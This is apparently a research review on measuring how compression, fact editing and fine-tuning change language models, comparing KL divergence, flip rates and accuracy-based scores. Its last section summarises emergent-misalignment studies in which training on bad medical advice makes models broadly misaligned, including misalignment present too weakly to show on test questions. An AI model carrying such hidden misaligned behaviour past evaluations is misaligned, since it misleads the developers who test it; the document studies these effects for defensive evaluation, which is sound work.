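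$J$ is the measure of concentration from the previous section. Two 100-token texts with the same mean KL illustrate how it affects the flip count. An edit changes every token's distribution equally in one text, but only 16 of the 100 distributions, again equally, in the other. The last two rows use Felicio's median values, 0.47 for $c$ and 1.05 for flips per unit of total variation.

| | All 100 tokens change | 16 tokens change |
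|---|---|---|
| KL at each changed token (nats) | 0.01 | 0.0625 |
| Mean KL (nats) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Square root of mean KL | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the square roots | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Jensen factor $J$ | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total variation | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Expected flip rate | 4.9% | 2.0% |

Mean KL is 0.01 nats in both texts, but the first has about two and a half times as many expected flips. Squaring makes large changes count for more in KL than in the number of flips, so a few strongly affected tokens can account for most of the KL while producing few flips.

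The median $J$ was 0.38 on GSM8K and 0.75 on natural text. With the medians for each text in the formula, a mean KL of 0.01 nats corresponds to changes in about 1.8% of token choices on GSM8K and 4.4% on natural text.

If an edit's damage is concentrated on one topic, the flip rate over the whole text would tend to be lower than the mean KL implies, but the rate on that topic could be much higher. In the second text of the example, both expected flips fall within the 16 affected tokens, so the flip rate among those tokens is 12%.

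### Comparing figures from different reports

Felicio also tested whether KL correctly ranks two compressed copies by flip rate. Among pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the copy with the smaller KL had more flips in only 0.2% of cases when both figures came from the same model and text. When the copies came from different models and texts, the ranking was wrong in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL can therefore be used to rank versions of an edit by overall flip rate, provided the text is the same and the edits behave like compression. It is less reliable for comparing figures from two papers.

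Felicio tested these relations more strictly by registering predictions before generating new texts, this time computer code, with eight of the models. Flips per unit of total variation were between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight. Three predictions about KL each failed for at least half the models, including one that every kind of alteration would follow nearly the same curve. In a second registered test, on three new models, the median ratio of flips to total variation was lower, at 0.91, for one model on code. Even so, when Felicio used one text to predict flips on another, the median error for each model was 10–16% with total variation and 34–53% with KL.

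Total variation is less useful for finding narrow losses because it can't exceed 1 at any token, so a topic that supplies 0.1% of the tokens can add at most 0.001 to the mean. In the earlier example, such a topic had a KL of 2 nats and everything else had 0.005. The topic accounts for 29% of the mean KL, but only about 2% of the mean total variation if its tokens lose as much probability as the word that fell from 0.90 to 0.08. Total variation is better for estimating how many token choices have changed, while KL responds more to a severe change in a few of them.

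The near-one ratio also requires measuring both figures at the same token positions. Qamar and colleagues measured total variation on the token right after the question but counted flips among whole answer options. After the same kind of 4-bit rounding, Teuken-7B had a total variation of 0.56 on PIQA with 4.8% of answers flipped, and Mistral-7B had a total variation of 0.03 on MMLU with 6.1% flipped. A model may start its answer with a different word but still prefer the same option, so total variation at the first token can be a poor predictor of changes in the final answer.

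Figures reported as KL can differ even more. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, estimated KL between many pairs of models on the same 10,000 texts. The median was 0.44 bits per byte of text after 8-bit quantization, 0.40 after fine-tuning and 2.2 between randomly paired models. At about four bytes per token, 0.44 bits per byte is roughly 1.2 nats per token. Felicio's median for rounding to 8 bits was 0.0009 nats, more than a thousand times smaller.

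The studies used different models and quantization methods, but much of the gap probably comes from their formulas for KL. Kishino and colleagues estimate KL from squared changes in the log-probability of each whole text, so small shifts in the same direction can add up over a text before they are squared. Felicio compares the two distributions separately at each token. A threshold for acceptable KL from one study would be meaningless in the other.

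### Changed answers and lost accuracy

The number of changed tokens doesn't determine the effect on accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, reduced accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which also considers the inputs each weight receives, raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

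Nikolić and colleagues looked for the same problem in 28 compressed copies of a Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model made by Mistral. Across all copies, a higher KL went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Most of that relation came from badly degraded copies. The correlation was 0.00 among Qwen copies with a KL of at most 0.064 nats and −0.24 among the 16 Devstral copies at or below 0.027 nats, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group that small.

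Nikolić and colleagues chose these cut-offs so that the remaining correlation would not be statistically significant, which makes the result partly circular. They therefore repeated the analysis on copies that kept at least 99% of the original's average score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. However, copies with nearly equal scores leave little variation for KL to explain. Each group also had only 16 to 22 copies, so the analysis could have missed a modest relation.

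Nikolić and colleagues also tried the median KL, the 99th percentile and KL measured only on the model's responses, but none of these ranked the good copies reliably either. KL computed separately for each coding problem was only 8–22% higher on problems a copy failed than on those it solved. When exactly one of two copies solved a problem, it was the copy with the lower KL in 42–49% of cases, slightly worse than chance. One reason may be that many different programs solve the same problem, so a copy can depart from the original model's wording and still be right.

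A KL at least as high as that of the degraded copies is therefore a useful warning, at least for compression. Below that level, differences in KL are a poor guide to which of two models performs better, so someone has to check the answers.

### Counting losses and gains separately

The direct check is to count separately the answers that change from right to wrong and those that change from wrong to right. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) argue for this because pieces of knowledge are not interchangeable. For example, learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They applied the check to nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after further training, using 12 benchmarks with about 100 subdivisions.

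In multiple-choice tests, some apparent losses are lucky guesses that didn't recur. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. If its accuracy before training is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all answers. A loss by chance requires a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer after it, when accuracy is $b$, so its expected frequency is

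$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b).$$

They subtract this from the observed share of right-to-wrong answers and set any negative result to zero. For example, suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and 10% of answers go from right to wrong. Lucky guesses were 6.7% of the original answers, and 30% of the later answers are wrong, so chance accounts for 2% and the corrected loss is 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, but their formula gives 8%.)

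The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. That is more reasonable for the large changes they studied, with answers sampled at random from the model's probabilities, than for a small edit scored on the most probable answer. A lightly edited model will mostly repeat its old guesses, so the uncorrected counts are safer for targeted edits. Suppose accuracy is 60% before and after an edit. The formula predicts that 5.3% of answers will go from right to wrong by chance, so if the edit turned 3% of answers from right to wrong, the corrected loss would be zero.

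Harmon and colleagues call a loss low if it affects less than 10% of answers, moderate if it affects 10% to 20%, and high if it affects more than 20%. Their results by type of training were as follows.

| Further training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or mathematics | Low to moderate across subjects | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, highest in mathematics |
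| Reasoning training from a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low, except in written mathematics |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

The third row shows why the counts must be separated by subject as well as by direction. A mean over all subjects would combine large gains in mathematics with large losses on questions about culture.

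In the last row, models trained only on code reasoning had consistently high losses and few gains, while models trained on a broader mixture did better. Narrow training data may cause more losses, although Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained all the results in this group.

A model can lose an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found that some code-trained models gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option, or put the answer inside a Python program. One mathematics model sometimes produced random text in several languages. These models may still have had the knowledge, and a different prompt might have brought it out. A user who asks in the ordinary way loses the answer in either case, but a developer would fix a formatting habit differently from a missing fact.

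### Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Suppose an edited model loses 15 answers that the original got right and gains 3 that it got wrong. McNemar's test estimates how easily this could happen by chance. It ignores the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong, since these show no difference between the two. If the edit had no overall effect, each of the 18 flips would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

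$$p=\frac{2}{2^{18}}\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{18}{i}=\frac{2\times 988}{262{,}144}\approx 0.008 .$$

The test gets its power from comparing answers to the same questions before and after the edit. If accuracy on 100 questions fell from 80% to 68%, a test that treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions would give a $p$ of about 0.05.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version, which tests only whether the model got worse and would give 0.004 here. They report that it can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3%, but whether it detects a loss that small depends on how many other answers flip. On 10,000 questions, a loss of 0.3 percentage points is a net loss of 30 correct answers. The one-sided $p$ is about 0.002 if 65 answers become wrong and 35 become right, but about 0.18 if 515 become wrong and 485 become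 right.

For the same reason, a test on a whole benchmark can miss a narrow loss. The previous section described an edit that made the model lose 30 correct answers in one MMLU subject while 418 answers elsewhere flipped at random. If the random flips split evenly, the whole benchmark has 239 losses and 209 gains, and the two-sided $p$ is about 0.17. The damaged subject alone has 30 losses and no gains, which would happen by chance about twice in a billion trials.

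Testing 57 subjects separately at the usual threshold of 0.05 could make about three appear damaged by chance. Dividing the threshold by 57 guards against these false alarms, but 15 losses against 3 gains would no longer pass the resulting threshold of 0.0009. A developer who suspects in advance that a particular topic was damaged can test only that topic and keep the 0.05 threshold. The questions also have to be reasonably independent, because fifteen rephrasings of one forgotten fact are closer to one loss than to fifteen.

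### Random noise and targeted edits

Averages such as KL work relatively well for compression because, by Felicio's measurements, compression affects token choices much as random noise does. Where the two leading tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap between them about as often as it widened it. Felicio also simulated random noise in the models' output scores, choosing the amount to match each compressed copy's KL. The simulation predicted the ratio of flips to total variation with a median error of about 3%.

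Compression can affect some texts more than others even when its effect on individual tokens resembles noise. Kishino and colleagues recorded how 8-bit quantization changed the log-probability of each of their texts and compared the pattern of changes between models. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.98 among eight models of the Llama 2 type and 0.91 among seven of the Llama 3 type, compared with 0.67 among models picked regardless of type. They conclude that quantization disturbs models in a structured way. This is compatible with noise-like changes in tokens, because an alteration can push close token choices in either direction equally often and still lower the probability of the same texts in every related model.

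A targeted edit is even less likely to act like noise, because its designer chooses what it should change, so the flip rate may not stay close to total variation. Felicio proves an upper limit on the flip rate for a given total variation, and the compressed models' flip rates were typically only 16% of that limit. An edit that shifted many nearly tied choices just enough to change the answer could therefore cause several times as many flips as compression does at the same total variation. Felicio did not test fine-tuning or edits to single facts, and advises measuring the ratio for fine-tuned models before relying on it.

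## What fact-editing experiments show about perplexity, accuracy and KL

Researchers have compared perplexity, accuracy and KL on models with edited facts as well as on compressed models. Most of the fact-editing evidence concerns ROME and MEMIT. In these experiments, the choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of measure. An edit can look harmless on Wikipedia text and ordinary test questions but do obvious damage when the prompt mentions the edited subject.

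### Edits that wreck the whole model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to edit three models one fact at a time, starting from the original weights each time. The edits came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as that the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. After each edit, they computed perplexity on 50 sentences from books, news and websites, and treated any value above 1,000 as a collapse. Of the individual edits, 77 caused a collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B.

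For each model, the edited version with the highest perplexity was tested on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, and on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Perplexity before and after | PIQA before and after | LAMBADA before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 61.4% → 0% |
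| Llama 2 7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the edits that caused collapse mostly had a single common word as their subject, at the start of the prompt. In Llama 2, the subject was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Jr.". *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces the effect with an edit that changes China's location to Antarctica. This edit raised perplexity 50-fold, while two ordinary edits left it nearly unchanged.

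Collapse is easy to miss because it is rare. The 85 cases in GPT-J are about 0.4% of CounterFact, so a researcher who tried 100 random edits would have a 68% chance of seeing none. Yang, Sun and colleagues suspect that earlier work overlooked the problem because it relied on samples and averages. The usual test of unrelated facts can miss it too. After one edit, which attributed an Apple product to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL passed this test even though its perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA answers were near random. After another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, the model failed the test although its perplexity and PIQA score were normal. These two examples were chosen, so they don't show how often the test is wrong.

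The single-edit experiments covered four editing methods and two datasets. They took about 43 days on one GPU, even with perplexity measured on only 50 sentences, so running full benchmarks after every edit wasn't practical.

To check whether perplexity tracks capability, Yang, Sun and colleagues made 23 edited versions of each model, with perplexities up to about 50,000. Task scores fell as perplexity rose. But most of the versions had perplexities between the original model's and 1,000, spaced roughly 50 apart. Llama 2 started at 37, so nearly all its edited versions were badly damaged, and the correlation is weak evidence about an edit that raises perplexity from 37 to 38.

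Another of their experiments is more informative about moderate damage. They applied 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B one after another, without restoring the weights between edits. The last column shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions where an answer is correct only if it exactly matches a listed one.

| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
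| Original | 37.3 | 78.5% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| After 107 ROME edits | 37.5 | 78.0% | 67.3% | 17.3% |
| After 107 MEMIT edits | 99.8 | 70.7% | 49.2% | 1.2% |

After the MEMIT edits, the model still answered most PIQA questions correctly, but its Natural Questions score fell almost to zero. Some of that drop may come from a change in how the model words its answers. Either way, the rise in perplexity indicates serious damage but doesn't show that accuracy fell most on factual questions. After the ROME edits, perplexity rose by less than 1%, too little to indicate the 1.3-point fall on Natural Questions, if that fall is real.

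### A thousand changed facts in Wikipedia text

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to change 1,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL at once. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose from 17.80 to 17.90, an increase in average loss of about 0.006 nats per token.

On prompts about the edited facts, however, the edited model's most probable token matched the original's only 14.4% of the time. That change was intended, but it shows how much can change without affecting perplexity on general text. If an edit had changed the answers to 1,000 other questions just as thoroughly, perplexity might well have been the same.

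The effect on perplexity varies by model. The same procedure raised perplexity from 7.43 to 7.66 (3%) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 9.46 to 10.78 (14%) in a small Llama model. The larger increase would probably make a developer look further, but the smaller one might not.

Holmov and colleagues also plot the KL divergence between the original and edited GPT-2 XL, which shows a shift even though perplexity stayed stable. They don't give a number for the shift or say which prompts they used. If the prompts were the edited facts themselves, much of the shift would be the intended effect of the edit.

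The difference between KL and perplexity is clearer in an attempt to undo the edits. A trained mask that sets 4.5% of the weights in one edited layer to zero made GPT-2 XL prefer the original fact again for 74% of edits not used in training. The masked model was closer to the original by KL than the edited model was, but its perplexity was higher, at 19.00. A developer who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that the mask took the model further from its original state. KL fell partly because the mask's training objective included it. But KL was computed on prompts about facts, so a developer who cares about the facts would still prefer it to perplexity.

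### Prompts that mention the edit

CounterFact's neighbouring prompts concern other subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. For the Darrieux edit, one covers Montesquieu's native language, which the model should still give as French. The usual comparison score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model gives the original answer ("French") a higher probability than the new one ("English").

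Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found two weaknesses in this test. The neighbouring prompts never mention the edited subject, so the test misses side effects that mentioning it can trigger. After a ROME edit that changed the Louvre's location to Rome, a small GPT-2 model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the word "Louvre" came just before the prompt. The score also compares only two probabilities, in this case those of "Paris" and "Rome", so it misses that the edit made "Vatican" more likely too.

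The CounterFact+ benchmark adds the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". Neighbourhood KL, a new measure introduced with it, compares the unedited and edited models' next-token distributions at the end of each neighbouring prompt. It is KL(unedited ‖ edited), averaged over the prompts.

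The table gives their results for GPT-J after single edits. Fine-tuning here means gradient descent on one layer, with a limit on how much each weight can change.

| GPT-J | Comparison score, CounterFact | Comparison score, CounterFact+ | KL, CounterFact (millionths) | KL, CounterFact+ (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | | |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
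| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.92 | 9.9 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, probably because a sentence ending in "English" makes "English" a more likely answer, so a fair comparison measures each edited model against the unedited one on the same prompts. On CounterFact, ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model and MEMIT 1 point below. On CounterFact+, ROME scores 30 points below, MEMIT 23 and fine-tuning 9. KL needs no such correction because it already compares the two models on the same lengthened prompt.

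Changing the prompts revealed more here than changing the measure. A developer who had only replaced the comparison score with KL would have seen almost no difference between ROME and fine-tuning on the original prompts. On the lengthened prompts, even the comparison score differs by 21 points between the two. KL also shows the difference, because lengthening the prompts raises it fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only by about 60% for fine-tuning.

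The KL figures are too small to be in nats. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also report that the average gap between the probabilities of the original and new answers on CounterFact+ was 0.11 in the unedited GPT-J and −0.12 after a ROME edit. A change of 0.23 requires an average total variation distance of at least 0.115, so by Pinsker's inequality the mean KL must be at least 0.026 nats. That is more than a thousand times the reported 18 millionths. The software probably divided each sum by the vocabulary size, about 50,000 tokens, as PyTorch's KL function does by default. Multiplying by 50,000 gives plausible values of about 0.9 nats for ROME and 0.5 for MEMIT. Such a division would shrink every figure by the same factor, so comparisons within the table are unaffected.

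Holmov and colleagues propose a mechanism that would explain why an edited fact spreads to other prompts. In their analysis, ROME and MEMIT write an unusually strong signal into the model, and later layers attend to it at the expense of the original fact. GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and gave the new answers 0.87 after ROME edits. A signal that strong could also affect the next sentence if the edited subject appears earlier in the text.

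CounterFact+ is an artificial test, since few users state a false fact and then ask about someone else. But in an ordinary conversation about the Louvre, just mentioning its name may be enough to trigger the same failure. The experiments also covered only single edits to models with at most 6 billion parameters.

### Two thousand edits under a weaker and weaker constraint

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of side effect by changing $\lambda$, the weight that MEMIT's objective gives to preserving other outputs. For each value, they used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch. The largest value was 10,000 times the smallest. They then compared the edited and original models at the last token of each neighbouring prompt, just before the answer begins.

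Besides KL, they measured top-k agreement. If $S_k$ and $S_k^*$ are the sets of the $k$ most probable tokens before and after the edit, it is

$$\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, this is the share of prompts on which the most probable first token stays the same.

| $\lambda$ | KL (nats) | Top-1 agreement | Comparison score | Exact-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0 | 100% | 89.3% | 21.3% |
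| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4% | 89.7% | 22.2% |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5% | 89.2% | 23.8% |
| 15,000 (typical) | 0.431 | 76.8% | 87.7% | 23.4% |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3% | 87.2% | 23.1% |
| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1% | 87.1% | 23.0% |

At the weakest constraint, 2,000 edits changed the first token on about a quarter of the neighbouring prompts. Yet the comparison score fell by only 2.2 points, and exact-answer accuracy rose slightly. A developer who relied on either score could have reported that the edits had almost no effect on neighbouring facts.

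Liu and colleagues trace this to three faults in scores based on a fixed answer. One is that the fixed answer often differs from what the model said before the edit. When a judge model compared Llama's original answers with those in the CounterFact dataset, they agreed on only 51% of the questions. Even when they agreed, the wording matched exactly only 35.7% of the time, because a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has the full name. On ZsRE, another common set of questions, the wording matched for just 0.5% of the answers that agreed.

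A model can also pass the comparison test without using the question. Llama's answer disagreed with the dataset's on 49% of CounterFact questions, yet it passed the test on 81.2% of those. These passes don't measure collateral damage, and may have occurred because the dataset's answer was more natural text than the alternative.

The comparison score's last fault is that it marks each question only as pass or fail. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.11 and the other tokens gain in proportion. If the edit's new answer ends up at 0.10, the model still passes, although KL is 0.97 nats and some other token may now be the most probable. The score detects only damage that pushes the model towards the edit's new answer.

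Felicio did not test fact edits, but these results also allow a rough check of how many answers change at a given KL. Dividing the share of changed first tokens by the square root of KL gives 0.35 to 0.38 for the five values of $\lambda$ in the table, and 0.39 to 0.45 for the same experiments on GPT-2 XL and a Qwen model. These ratios are within the range of 0.130 to 0.565 that Felicio found for compression, and the square-root relation holds quite well for each model.

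Felicio's range doesn't hold on ZsRE. At a KL of 0.046 nats, 17.4% of Llama's first tokens changed, where the range allows 3% to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, only 0.6% changed at 0.008 nats, about half the range's minimum for that KL. Changed answers therefore have to be counted for each set of prompts, which is easy to do with top-1 agreement.

### MEMIT against AlphaEdit

The choice of measure can also affect which editing method looks safer. AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's preservation term and restricts the edit to directions that should leave a sample of other facts unaffected. Liu and colleagues, who compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, point out that this protection is only approximate. ZsRE has no false alternative answers, so they replaced the comparison score with the share of answer tokens the model ranks first under teacher forcing.

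| | Exact-answer accuracy | Comparison or token score | KL (nats) | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 24.1% | 87.2% | 0.63 | 71.2% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 5.1% | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 6.8% | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |

By the older scores, the methods are level on CounterFact and AlphaEdit is slightly ahead on ZsRE. By KL and top-1 agreement, AlphaEdit changed the model more on both datasets. However, the comparison score sometimes reflects this difference too. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit scored about 5 points below MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and about 7 points below it in Qwen.

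Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on each dataset and checked whether the two rankings agreed. For Llama, the correlation between the rankings was 0.75 when methods were ranked by KL and 0.97 by top-1 agreement, but 0.28 by exact answers and −0.09 by token scores. This suggests that KL and top-1 agreement are more reliable, although four of the ten methods had almost identical results, so small differences decided their order. The KL ranking also has to be read alongside the success of the edits, because a method that does nothing would have a KL of zero. WISE, a method that stores new facts in separate parameters, had the lowest KL on CounterFact (0.09), but only 18.0% of its edits succeeded.

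### Sensitivity to change and sensitivity to loss

Liu and colleagues judge each measure by how closely it follows the strength of MEMIT's preservation term, which is the average change in a matrix's output on other inputs. KL and top-k agreement follow it perfectly in rank order on Llama. But the preservation term is itself a measure of change, so this result shows only that a measure taken inside the model agrees with measures taken at its output, not that KL detects lost knowledge better than accuracy does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the term doesn't uniquely determine how well an edit preserves other behaviour.

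The comparison score's rank correlation with the preservation term on CounterFact was 0.87 for Llama, 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 1.00 for Qwen, which is stronger than the paper's description of it as weakly correlated suggests. In Llama, the score ranked the edits in nearly the right order but barely changed. It fell from 77.8% to 68.4% in GPT-2 XL and from 85.8% to 68.5% in Qwen.

The comparison score fell by very different amounts at similar KL. It dropped by 0.1 points in GPT-2 XL at 0.31 nats, by 4.7 in Qwen at 0.40 and by 1.6 in Llama at 0.43. Either the comparison score missed losses in GPT-2 XL, or a KL of that size corresponds to much more lost knowledge in one model than in another. The experiment included no independent count of lost facts, so its results can't settle which explanation is right.

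Some of the KL may be harmless. On ZsRE, as $\lambda$ fell and KL rose to 1.03 nats, Llama's exact-answer accuracy rose from 0.2% to 4.8% and its token score from 38.5% to 42.9%. One explanation is that the original model opened its replies with a phrase such as "The answer is", and the edits, which train it to give the answer immediately, made it skip that phrase on other questions too. This would change the first token of many replies without removing any knowledge, but KL at the last token of the question would include every such change in full.

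A better test would start with the questions the model answered correctly before editing, however it worded the answers. A judge would then read the model's full answers after each edit and count those that had become wrong. Liu and colleagues used a judge model to check answers, but only before editing. If KL predicted the number of new errors better than the comparison score did, that would establish that KL detects capability loss and not only changes in the model's output.

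For now, the reason to use KL on neighbouring prompts is that it misses less damage than a comparison score does. If an edit made the model lose an answer, the probabilities at the point where the answer begins would normally change, so a small KL is stronger evidence that the edit is safe than a steady comparison score.

Evaluation practice has only partly changed. *FisherEdit* (2026) still uses the comparison score. *KLOD* (2026) counts how often the edited model predicts the same tokens as the original, a measure that does not depend on the dataset's answers but still uses teacher forcing. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports KL and top-k agreement in an appendix, alongside the older scores.

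Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, instead choose prompts according to how their edit might fail. Their method stops a model from reciting a memorised passage by making certain neurons contribute less to particular words in the passage. The risk is that the model also stops using those words where they belong. They therefore test other contexts in which a suppressed word is the correct next token, as well as measuring KL on random contexts and perplexity-style loss on Wikipedia articles. If the suppressed word is rare, it will seldom be the correct next token in random contexts or Wikipedia articles, so only the first test is likely to reveal that the model can no longer use it.

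## What happens when KL is used as a training penalty

A developer who can compute KL on a text can also train a model to keep KL low on that text. If this training prevents damage, KL must track something that matters. But the training also makes a low KL on that text less informative, because the developer has optimised the model to produce it.

### The penalised objective

Let $T$ be the examples that teach the new behaviour and $A$ a set of inputs on which the model shouldn't change. The developer minimises

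$$L(\theta)=L_T(\theta)+\beta\cdot\operatorname{mean}_{x\in A}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $L_T$ is the loss on $T$, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some researchers put the trained model first instead.

The penalty covers only inputs in $A$. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, KL on a set of inputs is roughly $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive predictions on that set are to each direction of change. A direction that hardly affects predictions on $A$ may strongly affect predictions on some other topic, and the penalty does little to stop training from moving the weights in that direction.

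For example, suppose an edit changes two weights by $a$ and $b$, which must add up to 1. KL is $2a^2$ on the topics in $A$ and $2b^2$ on a topic outside it. Without a penalty, gradient descent splits the change equally, and KL is 0.5 nats on both. With the penalty, the best solution is $a=0$ and $b=1$, so KL falls to zero on the protected topics and rises to 2 nats on the other one. If the outside topic depended on the same weight as the topics in $A$, the penalty would protect it too. Topics in a real network probably share some directions and not others, so finding out how far the protection spreads requires experiments.

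*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) raises this problem for reinforcement learning, where the usual KL penalty covers only inputs from the task the model is learning. It argues that such a penalty prevents forgetting only if those inputs are close enough to the old ones. KL on the old task does give a guarantee. If rewards span a range $B$, answers are $H$ tokens long and KL averages $\overline{D}$ per token, the average reward on the old task changes by at most

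$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{D}} .$$

When answers are scored 0 or 1, $B$ is 1. At a KL divergence of 0.001 nats per token and 200 tokens per answer, accuracy could still fall by up to 32 percentage points, so the guarantee is loose for long answers even when the developer has the right data.

### Keeping a harmful fine-tune narrow

Some of the best evidence for KL penalties comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on harmful answers in one field makes it give harmful answers in others. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) describes an attempt to produce a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

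Adding good advice from other fields to the training data didn't produce a model that gave bad medical advice without also becoming generally misaligned. General misalignment appeared even when bad advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice 1:12 removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A KL penalty worked much better. The researchers had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. They penalised KL divergence from the original chat model on both kinds of answer. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The researchers had not computed KL on those questions, so the protection extended beyond the data used for the penalty, at least to these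 questions.

When they removed the penalty and continued training, the general misalignment returned. They found that the generally misaligned solution fitted the medical examples better with a smaller change to the weights, and that random noise degraded it less, which may explain why it returned. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) calls the KL defence fragile because a little training without the penalty undoes it. It also found that the penalty made harmless tasks much harder to learn if they differed from what the model already did.

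More worryingly, a model trained with a weaker penalty at first seemed to have no general misalignment, but showed it when the researchers scaled up the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. The model had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for the test questions to reveal it. With a stronger penalty, the same scaling revealed no misalignment. A developer who has both the original and the edited weights can run the same check with little compute.

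Another group compared seven ways of limiting such side effects and also found that a KL penalty worked best. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, computed KL on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies, and tested the model on a separate set of general questions. The penalty balanced learning the task with behaving well elsewhere better than more elaborate methods did, such as constraining the model's internal activations. It also worked better than adding the same replies to the training data, because the replies came from other sources and training on them taught the model their particular patterns. The penalty instead kept the model close to its predictions from before this training.

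The protection didn't always carry over from one subject to another. In a second experiment, the group taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model then began to agree with wrong answers too. Protective examples about divisors stopped it from agreeing with wrong divisors, but examples on more distant subjects did not. The results varied considerably between runs, so this evidence is only suggestive. Neither group tested whether its models had lost factual knowledge.

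### Predicting forgetting from the new task

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that KL can predict forgetting even when the developer measures it only on the new task. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the drop on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and a coding test. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. They attribute this to reinforcement learning training on answers the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Supervised examples can move the model arbitrarily far from the original.

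To test this over many runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that classified images of clothing and judged whether digits were odd or even. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. KL on the digit images, with the original model first, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. KL in the reverse order explained 93%, and total variation distance explained 80%. No measure of change in the weights or activations explained more than 58%.

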